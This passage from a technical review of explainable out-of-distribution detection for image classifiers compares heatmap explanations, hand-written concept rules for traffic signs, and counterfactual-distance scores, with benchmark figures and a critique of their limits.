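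With ImageNet as the ID set and a ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.82 on near-OOD and 0.92 on far-OOD images. M and the relative distance did slightly worse on near-OOD images and slightly better on far-OOD ones. With a ResNet-50, the relative distance did better on both. Sevillano and colleagues chose the share of features to use based on near-OOD performance, so their near-OOD results are somewhat optimistic.

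The explanation shows the nearest training images and heatmaps for the features most strongly present in them. In one of the two examples, the network labelled a photograph from NINCO "fox", and the p-value was 2%. The heatmap for a feature that responds to fox faces marked a stone in the middle of the picture. Another heatmap marked background stones, which also appeared in the neighbouring photographs of foxes.

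This explains very well why the network chose "fox", but less clearly why the detector flagged the image. The heatmaps show features that the photograph shares with the foxes, which should make the distances smaller, so the user has to notice what the neighbours have that the photograph lacks. The other example also explains the classifier better than the detector. It is an ordinary photograph of a tench, a fish, with a p-value of 52%, and one of its three heatmaps marks the head of the man holding the fish. This is a useful warning, since it suggests that the classifier counts people in the picture as evidence for a tench.

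### Rules that people write

The method of Kirchheim and colleagues avoids the problem of naming concepts by choosing them in advance. For German traffic signs, they trained separate networks to recognise the type of sign, its colour and its shape. They then wrote rules such as

stop sign → red and octagon

Type, colour and shape can be combined in 1,720 ways, and the rules allow 43 of them, one for each type of sign. The detector flags any other combination. If the networks report a blue octagonal stop sign, the explanation is that stop signs have to be red. An engineer can read this rule, dispute it or change it without retraining the networks.

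The rules miss an unfamiliar image if the networks' outputs happen to form an allowed combination. For these images, the detector adds up the separate networks' softmax scores and flags the image if the total is too unusual. The explanation is then no better than the softmax baseline's.

A recognition error can also break a rule. If the colour and shape networks are each wrong on 2% of ordinary signs, and their errors are independent, about 4% of ordinary signs will break a rule. The operator then gets a clear but false explanation, for example that a normal stop sign is blue. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding concepts can only lower the chance that every network is right, and that adding rules can never make the detector accept more images.

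On traffic signs, the rules significantly improved detection over the same networks without rules and over existing scores. They helped less on photographs of 16 kinds of primates, where other methods often did better. The primate rules came from a hierarchy of categories in which a gibbon, for example, must also count as a lesser ape and an ape, and can't be a monkey. The ID photographs that these rules rejected look like false alarms, but 47% of them had a wrong class label, compared with 19% of all ID photographs.

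These rules worked because traffic regulations fix the colour and shape of every sign. It would be much harder to write a rule for dogs that covers every breed and excludes every wolf.

### Distance to another class

The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* scores an image by how far its features are from counterfactuals in the other classes. Like Liu and Qin's score, it relies on OOD images being closer to the class boundaries. For each class y other than the predicted one, the method finds a feature vector z_y that the network assigns to y, and computes

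s(x) = average over y of ‖z_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

where μ is the mean of the training features. Here low values indicate OOD images.

The method has two versions. In one, z_y is the nearest training image of class y. The other starts with the new image's features and replaces some of them with the neighbour's values until the predicted class changes. The table compares both versions with earlier scores on ResNet-18 networks, with results averaged over four OOD sets for each ID set.

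| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-200, AUROC | ImageNet-200, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.897 | 33% | 0.685 | 74% | 0.708 | 67% |
| Energy | 0.910 | 42% | 0.815 | 55% | 0.881 | 44% |
| Liu and Qin's distance | 0.932 | 24% | 0.820 | 51% | 0.902 | 35% |
| Counterfactual, nearest image | 0.913 | 29% | 0.971 | 14% | 0.926 | 34% |
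| Counterfactual, replaced features | 0.935 | 26% | 0.953 | 22% | – | – |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 may come from measuring distances to real training images. The paper's explanation, that the distance to the class boundaries is more accurate, is doubtful. The final layer is linear, so Liu and Qin's formula already gives the exact distance to the boundary between two classes, and the nearest training image of another class usually lies well beyond that boundary. Replacing features brings the counterfactual closer, but this version did worse on CIFAR-100.

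The improvement is also uneven. On ImageNet-200, the score accepted 1.6% of the images in OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, but 24% of the plants and animals and 35% of the textures. The earlier scores show no such advantage on OpenImage-O. On SSB-hard, the near-OOD set, the new score accepted 74%, compared with 66% for the softmax baseline. These results differ so much from those of related methods that they need independent replication.

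Computing the score takes about 9 milliseconds per image with 100 classes. Using only the 25 classes with the highest probabilities reduces this to 2 milliseconds and raises the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by about one percentage point.

### Changing the class without removing the flag

The search for counterfactuals also provides the explanation by showing the user the nearest training images from the predicted class and from the other classes. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as "3", although the 8 was closer to the training images of 2. None of the nearest images looked much like an 8, which suggested a new class. In another example, the network labelled an oddly written 5 as "0", but the closest images were 5s that visibly resembled it, so the user could recover the correct label.

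In both cases, the nearest images came from a class other than the predicted one. So the distances alone didn't distinguish the new digit from the badly written one, and the user had to tell them apart by eye. This is easy with digits but may not be with medical scans. The paper has no user study and acknowledges that the practical value of its explanations is hard to assess from its case studies.

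The more basic limitation is that these counterfactuals change the class, not the detector's decision. In the earlier example with two features, the class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and M flags (3, 5) because it is too far from both means in z₂. The shortest move that changes its class is to (0, 5), which raises M from 25 to 34. The shortest move that removes the flag is to about (3, 2.5). The first move changes only z₁ and the second only z₂, so the class counterfactual contains no information about the feature that caused the flag.

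Using a real training image as the counterfactual avoids such a strange point, but the image usually differs from the input in many features. It shows what a familiar image of another class looks like, without identifying which differences made the input unfamiliar. Ambiguous ID photographs can also be close to a boundary.

Explaining why the detector flagged an image would require finding the smallest recognisable change that makes the detector accept it. The paper cites a 2024 framework by Liznerski and others that generates counterfactuals for an anomaly detector's decisions. Such a method would still have to exclude changes that get the image accepted only by adding noise.
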